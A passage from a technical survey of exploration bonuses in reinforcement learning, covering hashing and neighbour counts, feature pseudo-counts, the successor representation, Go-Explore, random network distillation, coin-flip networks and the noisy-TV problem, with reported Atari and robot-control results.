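| (0.4, −1.2) | −0.4 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| Code | + + − | + + − | − + − |

The first two observations share a bucket, so after one visit to each, the count is 2 and the bonus is $0.71\beta$. The third is alone in its bucket, so its bonus is the full $\beta$.

A random row separates two observations with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The first two observations are 4.3 degrees apart, so they share a code 93 per cent of the time with three rows, 68 per cent with 16, and about once in 500 draws with 256. The designer therefore controls how coarse the grouping is by choosing $k$. *VDSC* (2024), which also counts with SimHash, describes this choice as a balance between generalising across states and distinguishing them. Because only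 angles matter, (2, 1) and (200, 100) share a code for every $k$, which may be harmless for some sensor readings but disastrous for others.

On four robot-control and physics tasks with sparse rewards, TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, earned no reward when random noise was its only means of exploration. With SimHash counts, it reached the goal in all four. Compared with VIME, a method that rewards information gained about the environment's dynamics, it did worse on a task with a running robot and better on one where a swimming robot gathers objects.

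Angles between raw images mean little, so Tang and colleagues also trained an autoencoder for the Atari experiments. This network compresses an image through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Each unit in that layer outputs a number between 0 and 1, and rounding these numbers gives a string of bits, which SimHash then shortens. Without further constraints, the network could encode the difference between two images as 0.6 against 0.7, which both round to 1. Adding random noise to the layer forces the network to spread the values of different images further apart. A penalty also pushes every unit towards 0 or 1, because a unit near 0.5 would keep flipping its bit during training, and the agent's old counts would then belong to the wrong buckets.

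The table gives average scores after 200 million frames. Every column uses the same learning algorithm, and the three columns with a bonus differ in the input to SimHash: raw pixels, a hand-designed summary of the screen called BASS, or the autoencoder's bits.

| Game | No bonus | Pixels | BASS | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 16.5 | 31.6 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| *Frostbite* | 2,869 | 4,683 | 3,150 | 5,214 |
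| *Gravitar* | 486 | 468 | 604 | 482 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 0 | 238 | 75 |
| *Solaris* | 2,758 | 2,897 | 1,201 | 4,467 |
| *Venture* | 121 | 263 | 616 | 445 |

No grouping is best on every game. BASS is the best of the three on *Venture* but cuts the score on *Solaris* by more than half. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, all three score far below the 3,439 points that the pseudo-count agent averaged in half as many frames. That comparison is unfair to hashing, though, because the pseudo-count agent also used a different learning algorithm and the mixed Monte Carlo update.

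Hashing also loses MBIE-EB's optimism about states the agent has never visited. Tang and colleagues' agent receives a bonus only after it reaches a new bucket, so it still relies on random actions to get there the first time.

### Counting neighbours within a radius

Two nearly identical observations can fall into different buckets. *SUN*, the goal-seeking method from September 2026, avoids this by counting neighbours within a radius $\rho$ (not a probability here). It first divides each coordinate by a measure of that coordinate's typical spread, so that one radius works for both positions and velocities.

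In spaces with few dimensions, the results were nearly the same for any radius of at least 0.1 times that spread. Even at 0.5, the counts preserved the shape of the visited region, such as the corridors of a maze. In principle, a radius can be too small, or so large that almost all observations are neighbours of each other, but none of the radii tested was that large.

In the eight-dimensional lunar lander task, by contrast, performance improved with every increase in the radius, and only the largest, 0.5, was adequate. The volume of a ball grows as $\rho^M$ in $M$ dimensions, so halving the radius leaves a quarter of the neighbours in two dimensions and 1/256 of them in eight. Suppose a million observations follow a bell curve in every dimension. Around the most crowded point, a ball of radius 0.25 contains about 31,000 of them in two dimensions but an expected 0.04 in eight, so even there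 an observation would usually count only itself. With a radius of 0.5, the expected number in eight dimensions is about ten. Once every count is one, the novelty term is the same for all goals, and the agent chooses goals only by how easy they are to reach.

Counts based on distances between raw images are ineffective, which is a reason to measure distances between features instead. *SUN* goes further and concludes that counts are ineffective for large spaces such as images, however one approximates them. That is too strong, since pseudo-counts helped agents make substantial progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2016.

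### Borrowing the features that predict value

An agent that estimates value already has a description of each state, and one can argue that two states differ in a way that matters only if they differ in the features that determine value. Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, put this into practice. Their agent estimates value as a weighted sum of $M$ features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_M$, each either 0 or 1, and its density model is a product over the same features:

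$$\rho_t(\phi) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} \frac{N_t(\phi_i)+\tfrac12}{t+1}.$$

Here $N_t(\phi_i)$ is the number of times in $t$ steps that feature $i$ has taken its current value. The usual pseudo-count formula turns the result into a count.

Suppose observations have three features and the agent has seen only (0, 1, 0), three times. The pseudo-count of (0, 1, 0) is 3.07, close to the true count. The agent has never seen (1, 1, 0), but that vector matches (0, 1, 0) in two features, so its pseudo-count is 0.49. The vector (1, 0, 1) doesn't match (0, 1, 0) in any feature, and its pseudo-count is 0.08.

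Multiplying the features together treats them as independent, so a new combination of familiar features can look familiar too. Suppose that in 100 steps the agent has held a key for 50 and stood by a locked door for the other 50, never both at once. The pseudo-count for standing at the door with the key is about 38, although this has never happened and is exactly what the agent should try. Sasikumar, who co-developed the method, accepts the independence assumption as a trade-off that makes the count easy to compute and able to learn from little data.

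Martin and colleagues tested the bonus on five Atari games, using a fixed set of hand-designed features that record coloured blobs and their relative positions. The only difference between their two agents was the way they explored. After 100 million frames (80 million for *Q\*bert*) the scores were:

| Game | $\epsilon$-greedy | Feature pseudo-count |
|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 400 | 2,745 |
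| *Venture* | 0 | 1,169 |
| *Frostbite* | 1,394 | 2,770 |
| *Q\*bert* | 3,895 | 4,112 |
| *Freeway* | 29.9 | 0 |

The agent scored zero in *Freeway*, standing still at the roadside and collecting bonuses for each new arrangement of traffic. It did better when the researchers lowered $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.035. Martin and colleagues read the failure as support for their principle, since many of the features active in *Freeway* are irrelevant to the best policy. The failure also shows that the principle is hard to satisfy. The features were supposed to be the ones that matter for value, but they were designed for Atari games in general, before the agent had played any.

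Martin and colleagues also acknowledged that they did not see how to extend the method to deep networks, whose features change throughout training.

### Similar if the same things follow

Another way to compare two states is to ask where the agent goes from each. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, records this as

$$\Psi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s'\}\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Bigr],$$

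the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ after starting from $s$. Two states are alike if their rows of $\Psi$ are alike, even if they look nothing like each other.

*Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (Machado and colleagues, 2018) found that the size of a state's row in $\Psi$ can serve as a count. The agent learns $\Psi$ from experience, starting from zeros. Each visit to a state moves its row part of the way towards its correct value, so a rarely visited state still has a small row, and the agent can use one over the row's size as a bonus.

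The size of a state's row in the successor representation signals novelty only while the row is being learned. In a task that never ends, the entries of every fully learned row sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, whether the agent has visited the state a thousand times or a million. To make the link with counting exact, Machado and colleagues analysed a variant that divides each transition count by the number of visits plus one. After $n$ visits the estimated probabilities sum to $n/(n+1)$ instead of 1, and this shortfall of $1/(n+1)$ reduces the row's sum. A neural-network version, which needs no density model of images, matched the best results of its time on hard Atari games when training data were limited.

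*Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeated the experiment on two small standard problems with a variant of $\Psi$ that also reflects the rewards along the way. On RiverSwim, $\epsilon$-greedy exploration earned a total reward of 25,000, the successor bonus 1.2 million and the new variant 3.0 million. The averages have the same order on SixArms, but the 95 per cent margins for both bonuses are wider than the averages, so that result is weak evidence. Both problems are also small enough for exact counting, and they cannot show whether either method groups unfamiliar observations sensibly.

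### Thumbnails

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) achieved very high scores on Atari games with a very crude grouping. It shrinks each frame to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey and treats all frames that become identical as one cell. The agent keeps an archive of the cells it has reached and the best route to each. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring those it has seldom picked, resets the game to that point, and tries random actions from there, adding any new cells to the archive. In a second phase, the agent learns to follow the best routes reliably under random disturbances, using a version of Salimans and Chen's method, which starts training near the end of a recorded game.

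*Go-Explore* averaged more than 43,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Replacing the thumbnails with cells defined by facts about the game, such as the player's position, the room and the keys held, raised the average above 650,000. On *Pitfall!*, where agents using the CTS and PixelCNN bonuses had scored no points, these cells gave almost 60,000. The search procedure was largely the same with both kinds of cell, so most of the gain presumably came from a better choice of which frames to treat as the same. These scores are not comparable with those of the other agents in this section, because those agents could not reset the game to a place of their choosing.

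### What a wrong count costs

Ali Taïga and colleagues analyzed MBIE-EB when it runs on groups of states instead of single states. The bound on the number of bad steps then grows with the square of the number of groups, so merging 10,000 states into 100 groups shrinks it by a factor of 10,000. But the agent may settle for a policy that falls short of the best by a margin that depends on how much the states in a group differ, and more data will not remove that margin.

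An agent over-explores and wastes time when the count is too low, but when the count is too high it under-explores and may never find the reward.

Their analysis also gives a condition for under-exploration. For each group, let $\mu$ be its actual frequency so far and $\rho$ the density model's probability for it, with $\mu'$ and $\rho'$ the same quantities after one more visit. Suppose that constants $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ satisfy

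$$a \le \frac{\rho}{\mu} \le b, \qquad c \le \frac{\rho'-\rho}{\mu'-\mu} \le d$$

at all times. Then the pseudo-count lies between $a^2c$ and $b^2d$ times the true count. With the $\beta$ that MBIE-EB's theorem prescribes, a bonus from such a model must under-explore unless $b = d = 1$. Since probabilities sum to one, a model that never overestimates a frequency has to match every frequency exactly, and in that case the pseudo-count is simply the true count. Any real density model fails this condition.

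Multiplying $\beta$ by $\sqrt{b^2d}$ rules out under-exploration but can cause over-exploration by a factor of up to $b^2d/(a^2c)$. If the model's probabilities and its reactions are both right to within a factor of two, $\beta$ has to be 2.8 times larger, and the bound on bad steps may grow 64-fold.

We can learn little from this theorem about whether the Atari agents explored too little, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ the prescribed $\beta$ is above 100, and the 2016 agents used 0.05. Two of Ali Taïga and colleagues' smaller examples are closer to practice. In the first, the agent starts each one-step episode in one of many interchangeable states. Going left always gives a reward of 0.001, and going right gives 100 once in 10,000 tries, which is ten times as much on average. The density model treats the starting states as alike, which inflates their pseudo-counts, and the agent can settle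 on going left before it has ever seen the large reward.

In the second, a grid of nine rooms with a reward in the far corner, the density model gave every cell in a room the same probability. The bonus drew the agent towards unfamiliar rooms but did not distinguish a cell beside a doorway from one in the middle. The agent needed a high rate of random actions to find its way out of each room, and with too few it failed completely. But it collected more reward than the exact-count agent during the first 10,000 steps, because it did not spend time exploring every cell.

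### What a useful similarity would have to preserve

In the theory of state abstraction, two states may share a group if, for every action, their expected rewards and their probabilities of moving to each of the other groups differ by at most a small amount $\eta$. Ali Taïga and colleagues use this rule as their main example of a safe grouping.

The rule addresses the failures described above. It would merge the levels of *Q\*bert* regardless of colour. It would not treat a whole room as one state, because a step that leads into the next room from the doorway does not do so from the middle. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, two frames of a locked door may differ only in the few pixels that show whether the player has a key, but the rule separates them because the door opens only with the key. In *Freeway*, it takes account of the cars that are about to reach the chicken and can ignore the rest.

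Applying the rule requires knowing the rewards and transitions, which the agent is exploring to learn. A grouping fixed in advance, such as a random hash or a thumbnail, is a guess about them. A learned grouping can improve on that guess, but it has to stay fixed while the counts accumulate. *SUN* freezes its scales early in training for this reason. If a few distant observations stretched the scale, two old points could become neighbours even though neither was included in the other's count.

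Until the agent finds its first reward, it has no evidence that any state is worth more than another, so features trained only to predict value have no basis for telling states apart. This period lasts longest in the hardest exploration problems, where the features have to be learned from some other signal, such as how well they predict the agent's own actions.

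## Can the error of a predictor stand in for a count?

A neural network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data than on other inputs. If an agent keeps training a network on everything it observes, the network's error on a new observation is a rough sign of how unfamiliar that observation is. To compute the error, the agent needs only a prediction task whose answer it can check, not a density model or a table of buckets. The choice of task determines what else, apart from unfamiliarity, can make the error large.

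### Predicting the next observation

An obvious task is to predict the result of an action. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, built a bonus on this idea for Atari games. An autoencoder compresses each frame into features $\sigma(s)$. A small network *M*, the forward-dynamics model, takes these features and the action and predicts the features of the next frame. Its error is

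$$e_t = \lVert \sigma(s_{t+1}) - M(\sigma(s_t), a_t)\rVert^2,$$

and the bonus is $\beta\,\bar e_t/(tC)$, where $\bar e_t$ is the error divided by the largest error so far and *C* is a constant. Because of the division by *t*, all bonuses fade with time. An equally surprising event earns a hundredth as much at step one million as at step 10,000, even if the agent has never been there before.

The compression was necessary because a model that predicted raw pixels gave nearly the same bonus at most steps. Stadie and colleagues compared DQN agents on 14 games after five million steps. In *Bowling*, the agent without the bonus settled on knocking down six pins per frame and scored 68. For the agent with the bonus, the forward model soon predicted that outcome well, so the bonus for it shrank, the agent tried other release points, and the score rose to 133. The bonus also raised the *Seaquest*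 score from 2,106 to 4,472, but it lowered the *Q\*bert* score, as the previous section described, and left *Montezuma's Revenge* at zero.

Stadie and colleagues pointed out that their method treats every misprediction as a fault in the model. If the outcome is partly random, the error stays high even after the model has learned all there is to learn. A curious agent is then drawn to random events that it can never learn to predict, which is called the noisy-TV problem.

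Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a model that outputs a probability for each possible next state. Ideally, the bonus would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, which is zero once the model is right. Since the true probabilities are unknown, they used the surprisal, $-\log P_\phi(s'|s,a)$, which on average exceeds that divergence by the entropy of the environment's transitions. They argued that this excess may do little harm, because the agent should find the reward long before the model is perfect. They also tried learning progress, the rise in the log-probability of a transition over the last few model updates, which fades to zero even when the environment is random. On simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, surprisal was more reliable. In a simple car-on-a-hill task,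 the model learned the dynamics so fast that learning progress was zero throughout and the agent had no bonus.

### Predicting only what the agent can affect

An agent watching leaves move in a breeze cannot predict where each leaf will be, so a bonus for error in predicting pixels never fades, although the leaves are irrelevant to anything the agent does. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used this example in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. They divided the causes of change in an observation into things the agent controls, things it does not control but that can affect it (such as another driver's car), and things it neither controls nor is affected by. They argued that features for curiosity should capture the first two kinds and ignore the third, which includes the leaves.

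Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) learns such features $\phi$ with an inverse model, a network that sees the features of two successive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and the bonus is its error,

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale. The inverse model gives the features a reason to carry information. If the forward model's error were the only training signal, the features could become constant, which would make them perfectly predictable and useless.

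This training doesn't ensure that the features include things that affect the agent but are outside its control. In *Freeway*, a network can usually distinguish "up" from "wait" using the chicken alone, so the training does little to make it represent the cars.

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room maze in the 3D game *Doom*, where the only reward is for finding a vest. A3C without a bonus never found the vest from a room 270 steps away, while ICM and a version that predicted pixels both did. From 350 steps away, the pixel version always failed, and ICM reached a perfect score in two of three runs. The researchers then replaced 40 per cent of the image with white noise in the 270-step task. ICM still got a perfect score, while the pixel version did much worse.

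In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained only on the ICM bonus crossed over 30 per cent of the first level, then stopped at a pit that takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. The same policy covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training, but only 98 after more training there on curiosity alone. Pathak and colleagues explained that the agent could not get past a hard spot and could already predict everything leading up to it well, so the bonus fell almost to zero and the policy slowly degraded.

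### Imitating a random network

Learned features turned out to matter less than this suggests. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) compared forward-dynamics bonuses in four feature spaces: raw pixels, inverse-model features, the features of a variational autoencoder, and the outputs of a random network that never trains. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, took from that study that random features typically work as well as any other. They went a step further and dropped the dynamics. In random network distillation (RND), the task is to predict the random features of an observation from that same observation:

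1. Create a target network *f* with random weights and never change them. It turns an observation *x* into a vector $f(x)$.
2. Create a predictor network $\hat f$ with different random weights.
3. When the agent reaches *x*, pay the bonus $\lVert\hat f(x)-f(x)\rVert^2$.
4. Train the predictor on the agent's recent observations to reduce the same quantity, so that its output moves towards the target's.

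The target's output says nothing useful about the game. It only gives the predictor something to get wrong in unfamiliar places. Burda and colleagues list four reasons why any predictor may be wrong:

- It has seen too few similar examples, which is epistemic uncertainty.
- The answer is partly random, which is aleatoric uncertainty.
- The input lacks necessary information, or the network is too simple to represent the answer.
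- Training has failed to find the best predictor that the network could represent.

RND removes randomness as a cause of prediction error, because the target always gives the same output for the same observation. It also removes missing information and limited capacity, because that output depends only on the observation and the predictor can represent the target. The remaining causes are lack of data, which the error is meant to measure, and imperfect training.

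An ideal training method might find a predictor that matches the target everywhere, and the bonus would then vanish even in places the agent had never seen. To check whether this happens in practice, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of handwritten digits. Each training set was the same size and mixed zeros, which stood for familiar states, with a varying number of examples of another digit. The error on new images of that other digit was high when the predictor had seen few examples and fell steadily as the number grew. Ordinary gradient descent therefore did not generalise so well that it removed the bonus for unfamiliar images.

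### Scales, endings and two value functions

The target network cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs because its weights are frozen. If all inputs are small, its outputs barely differ. To prevent this, Burda and colleagues subtract a running mean from each pixel, divide by a running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. The size of the prediction error also varies between games and over time, so they divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its discounted sums.

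Burda and colleagues then had to decide how "game over" should affect the bonus. If the return ends there, an agent that fails a difficult jump towards a possible secret room loses all future bonuses, so it learns to avoid such risks, even though failing only means starting again. They therefore let the return from bonuses continue across episodes. Doing the same with the game's points would let the agent exploit the game by collecting an easy reward near the start, dying on purpose and repeating.

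The agent therefore learns a separate value function for each of the two sums of reward, as two outputs or "heads" of one network, and adds them. It can also discount the two sums differently. The best results came from discount factors of 0.999 for the game's points and 0.99 for the bonus, so the agent looked about ten times further ahead for points than for novelty.

When an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge* received only the bonus, it found more rooms if the bonus was counted across episode endings, up to 21 in one run. When it also received the game's points, counting the bonus this way still led to more rooms but about the same score. Using two value heads, one for each reward, did no better than using one when both rewards ended with the episode, contrary to what Burda and colleagues expected. Two heads therefore help because they allow the bonus to be counted across episodes while the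 game's points are counted within each one.

### The Atari results of 2018

The agents learned with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. Each agent trained on 1.97 billion frames from 128 copies of a game, and the emulator randomly repeated actions to keep agents from memorising routes. The table lists average final scores, the best earlier results without demonstrations or special access to the game, and average human scores.

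| Game | PPO with RND | PPO alone | Best earlier agent | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,813 | 1,188 |

RND made a large difference in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Private Eye* and *Venture* and little or none in the other games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally finished the level. Replacing RND's task with forward dynamics in the same random features cut the score in that game to 400.

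Part of the progress came from training on more data. The pseudo-count agent of 2016 had trained on about a twentieth as many frames as RND, and PPO reached 2,497 with no bonus. According to Burda and colleagues, random play leaves the first room once every few million steps, so very long training makes some progress without directed exploration. Wayfarer's median score in 2026 was lower than RND's average, but it used a tenth as many frames.

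Finishing the first level requires opening two locked doors at the end. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key can open any door but is used up in doing so. The agent therefore has to leave two doors it could open closed, giving up immediate points for a much later reward. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points, and the agent saved them only rarely, by accident. They concluded that RND handles local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not decisions coordinated over a long time.

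They also noticed that once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suggested that the error stays high because these dangerous moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in the training data.

### What the error measures

RND worked in practice before anyone could say what its error measured. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) explained what it measures for infinitely wide networks, an idealisation in which the effects of training have exact formulas.

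An ensemble is several networks trained on the same data from different starting points, and their disagreement measures uncertainty. If the target and predictor in RND have *K* outputs each, half the average squared error of a fully trained predictor has exactly the same distribution as the variance among $K+1$ separately trained networks. The error is halved because it contains the randomness of two networks, the target and the untrained predictor. A single target and predictor can therefore replace an ensemble for measuring uncertainty.

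The simplest case has one training observation, $x_1$. Let $e_0(x)$ be the predictor's error at *x* before training, and let *s* be the similarity between *x* and $x_1$, meaning the share of a correction made at $x_1$ that carries over to *x*. Every observation has similarity 1 to itself. After complete training, the error at *x* is

$$e(x) = e_0(x) - s\,e_0(x_1).$$

Over all random starting weights, let the initial errors have variance 1. Assume also that their covariance between *x* and $x_1$ is *s*, so that the same similarity governs both the starting errors and the learning. This is the matching-kernels case. The expected squared error is then

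$$1 + s^2 - 2s\cdot s = 1 - s^2.$$

After one visit, an observation with a similarity of 0.9 to the visited one keeps 0.19 of its initial uncertainty, and an observation with a similarity of 0.5 keeps 0.75. The visit therefore removes most of the bonus from close neighbours and little from less similar observations.

The two similarities differ in ordinary RND. If the initial errors have covariance 0.8 while *s* is 0.9, the remaining fraction is $1 + 0.81 - 1.44 = 0.37$. Zanger and colleagues constructed a special target network that makes the two similarities match, and proved that the error is then a random draw from the exact Bayesian uncertainty of an infinitely wide network. The theory doesn't account for the finite width of real networks or for how their learned features change during training. In a numerical test with ten training points, the gap between RND errors and ensemble variances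 shrank as the networks became wider.

### Why the bonus fades at all

At the training point, $s = 1$ and the remaining fraction is zero, so a fully trained predictor has no error there, whether the agent has visited it once or a thousand times. If RND's bonus keeps falling as visits accumulate, that is because training is unfinished.

The number of visits to an observation affects RND's bonus only through the amount of training. Suppose that each visit triggers one training step, which removes 1 per cent of the remaining error at that observation. The bonus, which is the squared error, would fall to $0.99^{200}$, or 13 per cent, of its initial value after 100 visits and to about two billionths after 1,000. A bonus of $1/\sqrt N$ would fall to 10 per cent and 3 per cent. With ten training steps per visit, RND's bonus would reach 13 per cent after ten visits instead of 100.

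The error of a real network doesn't follow such a clean curve, because training on one observation also changes the predictions for others, but it still depends on how much the network has been trained. When Burda and colleagues increased the number of game copies from 32 to 128, they trained the predictor on a random quarter of the data so that the bonus would not fade faster.

One visit is enough for the predictor to learn the target's output because that output contains no noise, whereas estimating a slot machine's average payout takes many pulls. In a deterministic game, a bonus that vanishes after a few visits may be harmless, since one try can reveal what an action does. When outcomes are random, an agent whose bonus fades much faster than $1/\sqrt N$ can fall into Kolter and Ng's slot-machine trap.

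Noise in the training labels would change this. Zanger and colleagues note that a noise term is easy to add to the Bayesian formula. If the label noise has variance $v$, the uncertainty at a point after *n* visits is $v/(n+v)$ of its original value. For $v=1$ this is $1/(n+1)$, which is close to the inverse of the visit count.

### Counting with coin flips

The coin-flip network (CFN), introduced by Lobel and colleagues in 2023, learns from random labels. Each time the agent visits a state, it flips a coin to choose a label of +1 or −1 and stores the label with the state. A network then learns to predict the label from the state. The same state can have different labels, so the network cannot always predict them correctly, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of all the labels for that state.

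After *n* visits with labels $c_1,\dots,c_n$, the expected square of that average is

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i c_i\Bigr)^2\Bigr]=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E[c_ic_j]=\frac{n}{n^2}=\frac1n.$$

Each label squared is 1, which contributes *n* to the sum, and the products of different flips average zero.

With four visits there are 16 equally likely sequences of flips. In two of them, all four flips agree, so the average is ±1 and its square is 1. In eight, three flips agree, so the average is ±½ and its square is ¼. In the other six, the flips cancel, so the average and its square are both 0. The expected square is $(2\cdot1+8\cdot\tfrac14)/16=\tfrac14$, which is one over the count.

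A single coin can only give 0, ¼ or 1 here, which is a poor estimate. Lobel and colleagues therefore flip $d=20$ coins at each visit, train a network with 20 outputs and average the squares. For four visits, this brings the standard deviation of the estimate down from 0.31 to 0.07, so the implied count is typically between about 3 and 5.5. The bonus is the square root,

$$\sqrt{\tfrac1d\lVert f_\phi(s)\rVert^2}\approx\frac1{\sqrt{N(s)}}.$$

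They also proved that coin flips give the least noisy estimate of any labels with mean 0 and variance 1.

More training drives RND's error at a visited state towards zero, but it brings CFN's output closer to the average label and so to the right count. CFN can therefore train repeatedly on random batches of old states, which the theory of density-based pseudo-counts rules out.

For states that the agent has never visited, the count depends on how the network generalises. Lobel and colleagues showed that, for a linear network, the expected squared output at a state $s$ is $s^\top(S^\top S)^{-1}s$, where the rows of the matrix $S$ are the states visited so far. When each state is a vector with a single 1 in its own position, $S^\top S$ is a diagonal matrix of visit counts and the formula gives $1/N(s)$. For other vectors, the formula in effect uses counts of how often each direction has occurred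 in the data.

Two additions made CFN more accurate in practice. Training samples states with low estimated counts more often, because they would otherwise be rare in the batches, and a fixed random network is added to the output so that new states start with a bonus of about 1.

Lobel and colleagues used that second addition to test the argument about RND. They replaced all the coin flips with zeros, so that the trainable part only had to cancel the fixed random network. It does this by learning to imitate that network, which is essentially RND. States visited more than once then had almost no bonus, while states visited exactly once split into a group with a high bonus and a group with a low one. Lobel and colleagues suggested that the network had already trained on the low group but not yet on the high one. If so, training had erased the bonus after a single visit, as the infinite-width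 theory predicts.

### How the two compare

In the grid where PixelCNN's bonuses had been inaccurate, Lobel and colleagues found that CFN's bonuses closely followed $1/\sqrt N$. RND's bonuses had the right trend but scattered much more, and at high counts they fell faster than $1/\sqrt N$. CFN was also more accurate than RND in an image-based taxi game. A random policy collected all the data in that test, so differences in where the agents went cannot explain the result.

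The more accurate count did not always improve learning. In the deterministic grid, agents using either bonus did about equally well, and CFN's advantage grew as the researchers replaced more of the agent's actions with random ones. On nine tasks with a simulated robot arm, CFN won six, tied one and lost two. It did better than RND on four of five tasks with a robot hand or a four-legged robot, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. On *Montezuma's Revenge* the two scored about the same, but CFN was ahead when the emulator repeated actions more often than usual.

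These results fit the theory that accurate counts matter most when outcomes are random. However, CFN's inventors ran the experiments, and they tuned both methods on the robot tasks but used published settings for RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*. On that game, CFN stored 20 million states and its runs reserved 160 gigabytes of memory, ten times as much as the other runs. CFN still performed respectably with a quarter as many stored states.

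### Repairing RND

Others have tried to give RND a count without replacing it. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes two faults in RND's bonuses. Before any training, the bonuses differ from state to state although every state is equally new, because the random target outputs extreme values for some states. After long training, the bonuses no longer reflect how often a state has been visited.

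Their method, distributional RND, has several fixed random targets and trains the predictor at each visit on one of them, picked at random. As with coin flips, the best prediction $f_*(x)$ is an average of *n* random draws. The agent can compute the mean $\mu(x)$ of the targets' outputs and the mean $B_2(x)$ of their squares, because the targets never change, and

$$\frac{f_*(x)^2-\mu(x)^2}{B_2(x)-\mu(x)^2}$$

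has an expected value of $1/n$. If the targets output only +1 and −1, then $\mu=0$ and $B_2=1$, and the formula is CFN's. The full bonus is a weighted sum of the square root of this estimate and the squared distance between the prediction and $\mu$. The distance term has the most influence early on, when the estimate is noisy. With a single target and all the weight on the distance, the method is RND.

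On 100 small artificial datasets, Yang and colleagues found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal bonuses before training was 0.038 for RND and 0.007 for the new bonus. After training, the divergence from $1/\sqrt n$ was 0.095 for RND and 0.048 for the new bonus. Averaged over five runs, agents with the new bonus learned faster and reached higher final scores than those with RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Gravitar* and *Venture*.

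The estimate can be far off, though. Suppose two targets output 1 and 3 for some observation, so that $\mu=2$ and $B_2=5$. After one visit, the best prediction is either 1 or 3, and the formula gives −3 or 5, respectively. These average to the correct value of 1, but −3 has no real square root.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses the squared distance from the mean instead, $(f_*-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the targets. In the same example this gives exactly 1 either way. The targets are draws from a normal distribution around the output of one fixed network, as if there were infinitely many target networks. By the coin-flip result, normal draws give a noisier estimate than ±1 labels would, and the difference is largest at the first few visits.

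They also bounded the bonus by a sum of two terms,

$$\lVert f-\mu\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \mathbb E\,\lVert f_*-f\rVert^2,$$

where *f* is the current predictor and $f_*$ the fully trained one. (In general, squared distances obey this only with an extra factor of two on the right.) The $\sigma^2/n$ term falls with the count, and the other measures how much training is left to do. RND is the case $\sigma^2=0$, in which the count term disappears and only the unfinished training remains.

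Distributional RND has since spread beyond exploration. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the method's count estimate to correct the reward of an agent that learns by imitating an expert, applying it to the compressed states of a learned model of the environment. Even with accurate counts, an agent still receives the full bonus for every frame of a screen of static, because each frame is new and has a true count of one.

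## When does seeking novelty fail to produce knowledge?

An agent facing a television that shows static sees a new picture at every step and learns nothing from it. A curious agent's attraction to such random events is called the noisy-TV problem, and it is easiest to see when the exploration bonus is prediction error. If the error is measured as surprisal, even a perfect model has an average error equal to the entropy of the outcome, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and 200 bits for a screen of 200 random black-or-white pixels. An agent that maximises this bonus stays at the television, because a corridor that its model predicts perfectly gives no bonus.

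An event can keep prediction error high without being truly random. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, describe a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. Physics determines where each key ends up, but the positions are so hard to predict that the error stays high, and the arm may go on shaking the keys instead of trying another object. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* adds that a weak learning algorithm, too simple a model or hidden information can also keep the error high.

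### A television in a maze

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" (2018) did not find random events distracting the agent in any of its games, so it tested for the problem in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward only on reaching it. PPO never reached the goal without a bonus, but with a bonus for prediction error it typically learned to reach it every time. Adding a television and an action that changed the channel at random slowed learning drastically, although some agents still came to reach the goal consistently if training ran long enough.

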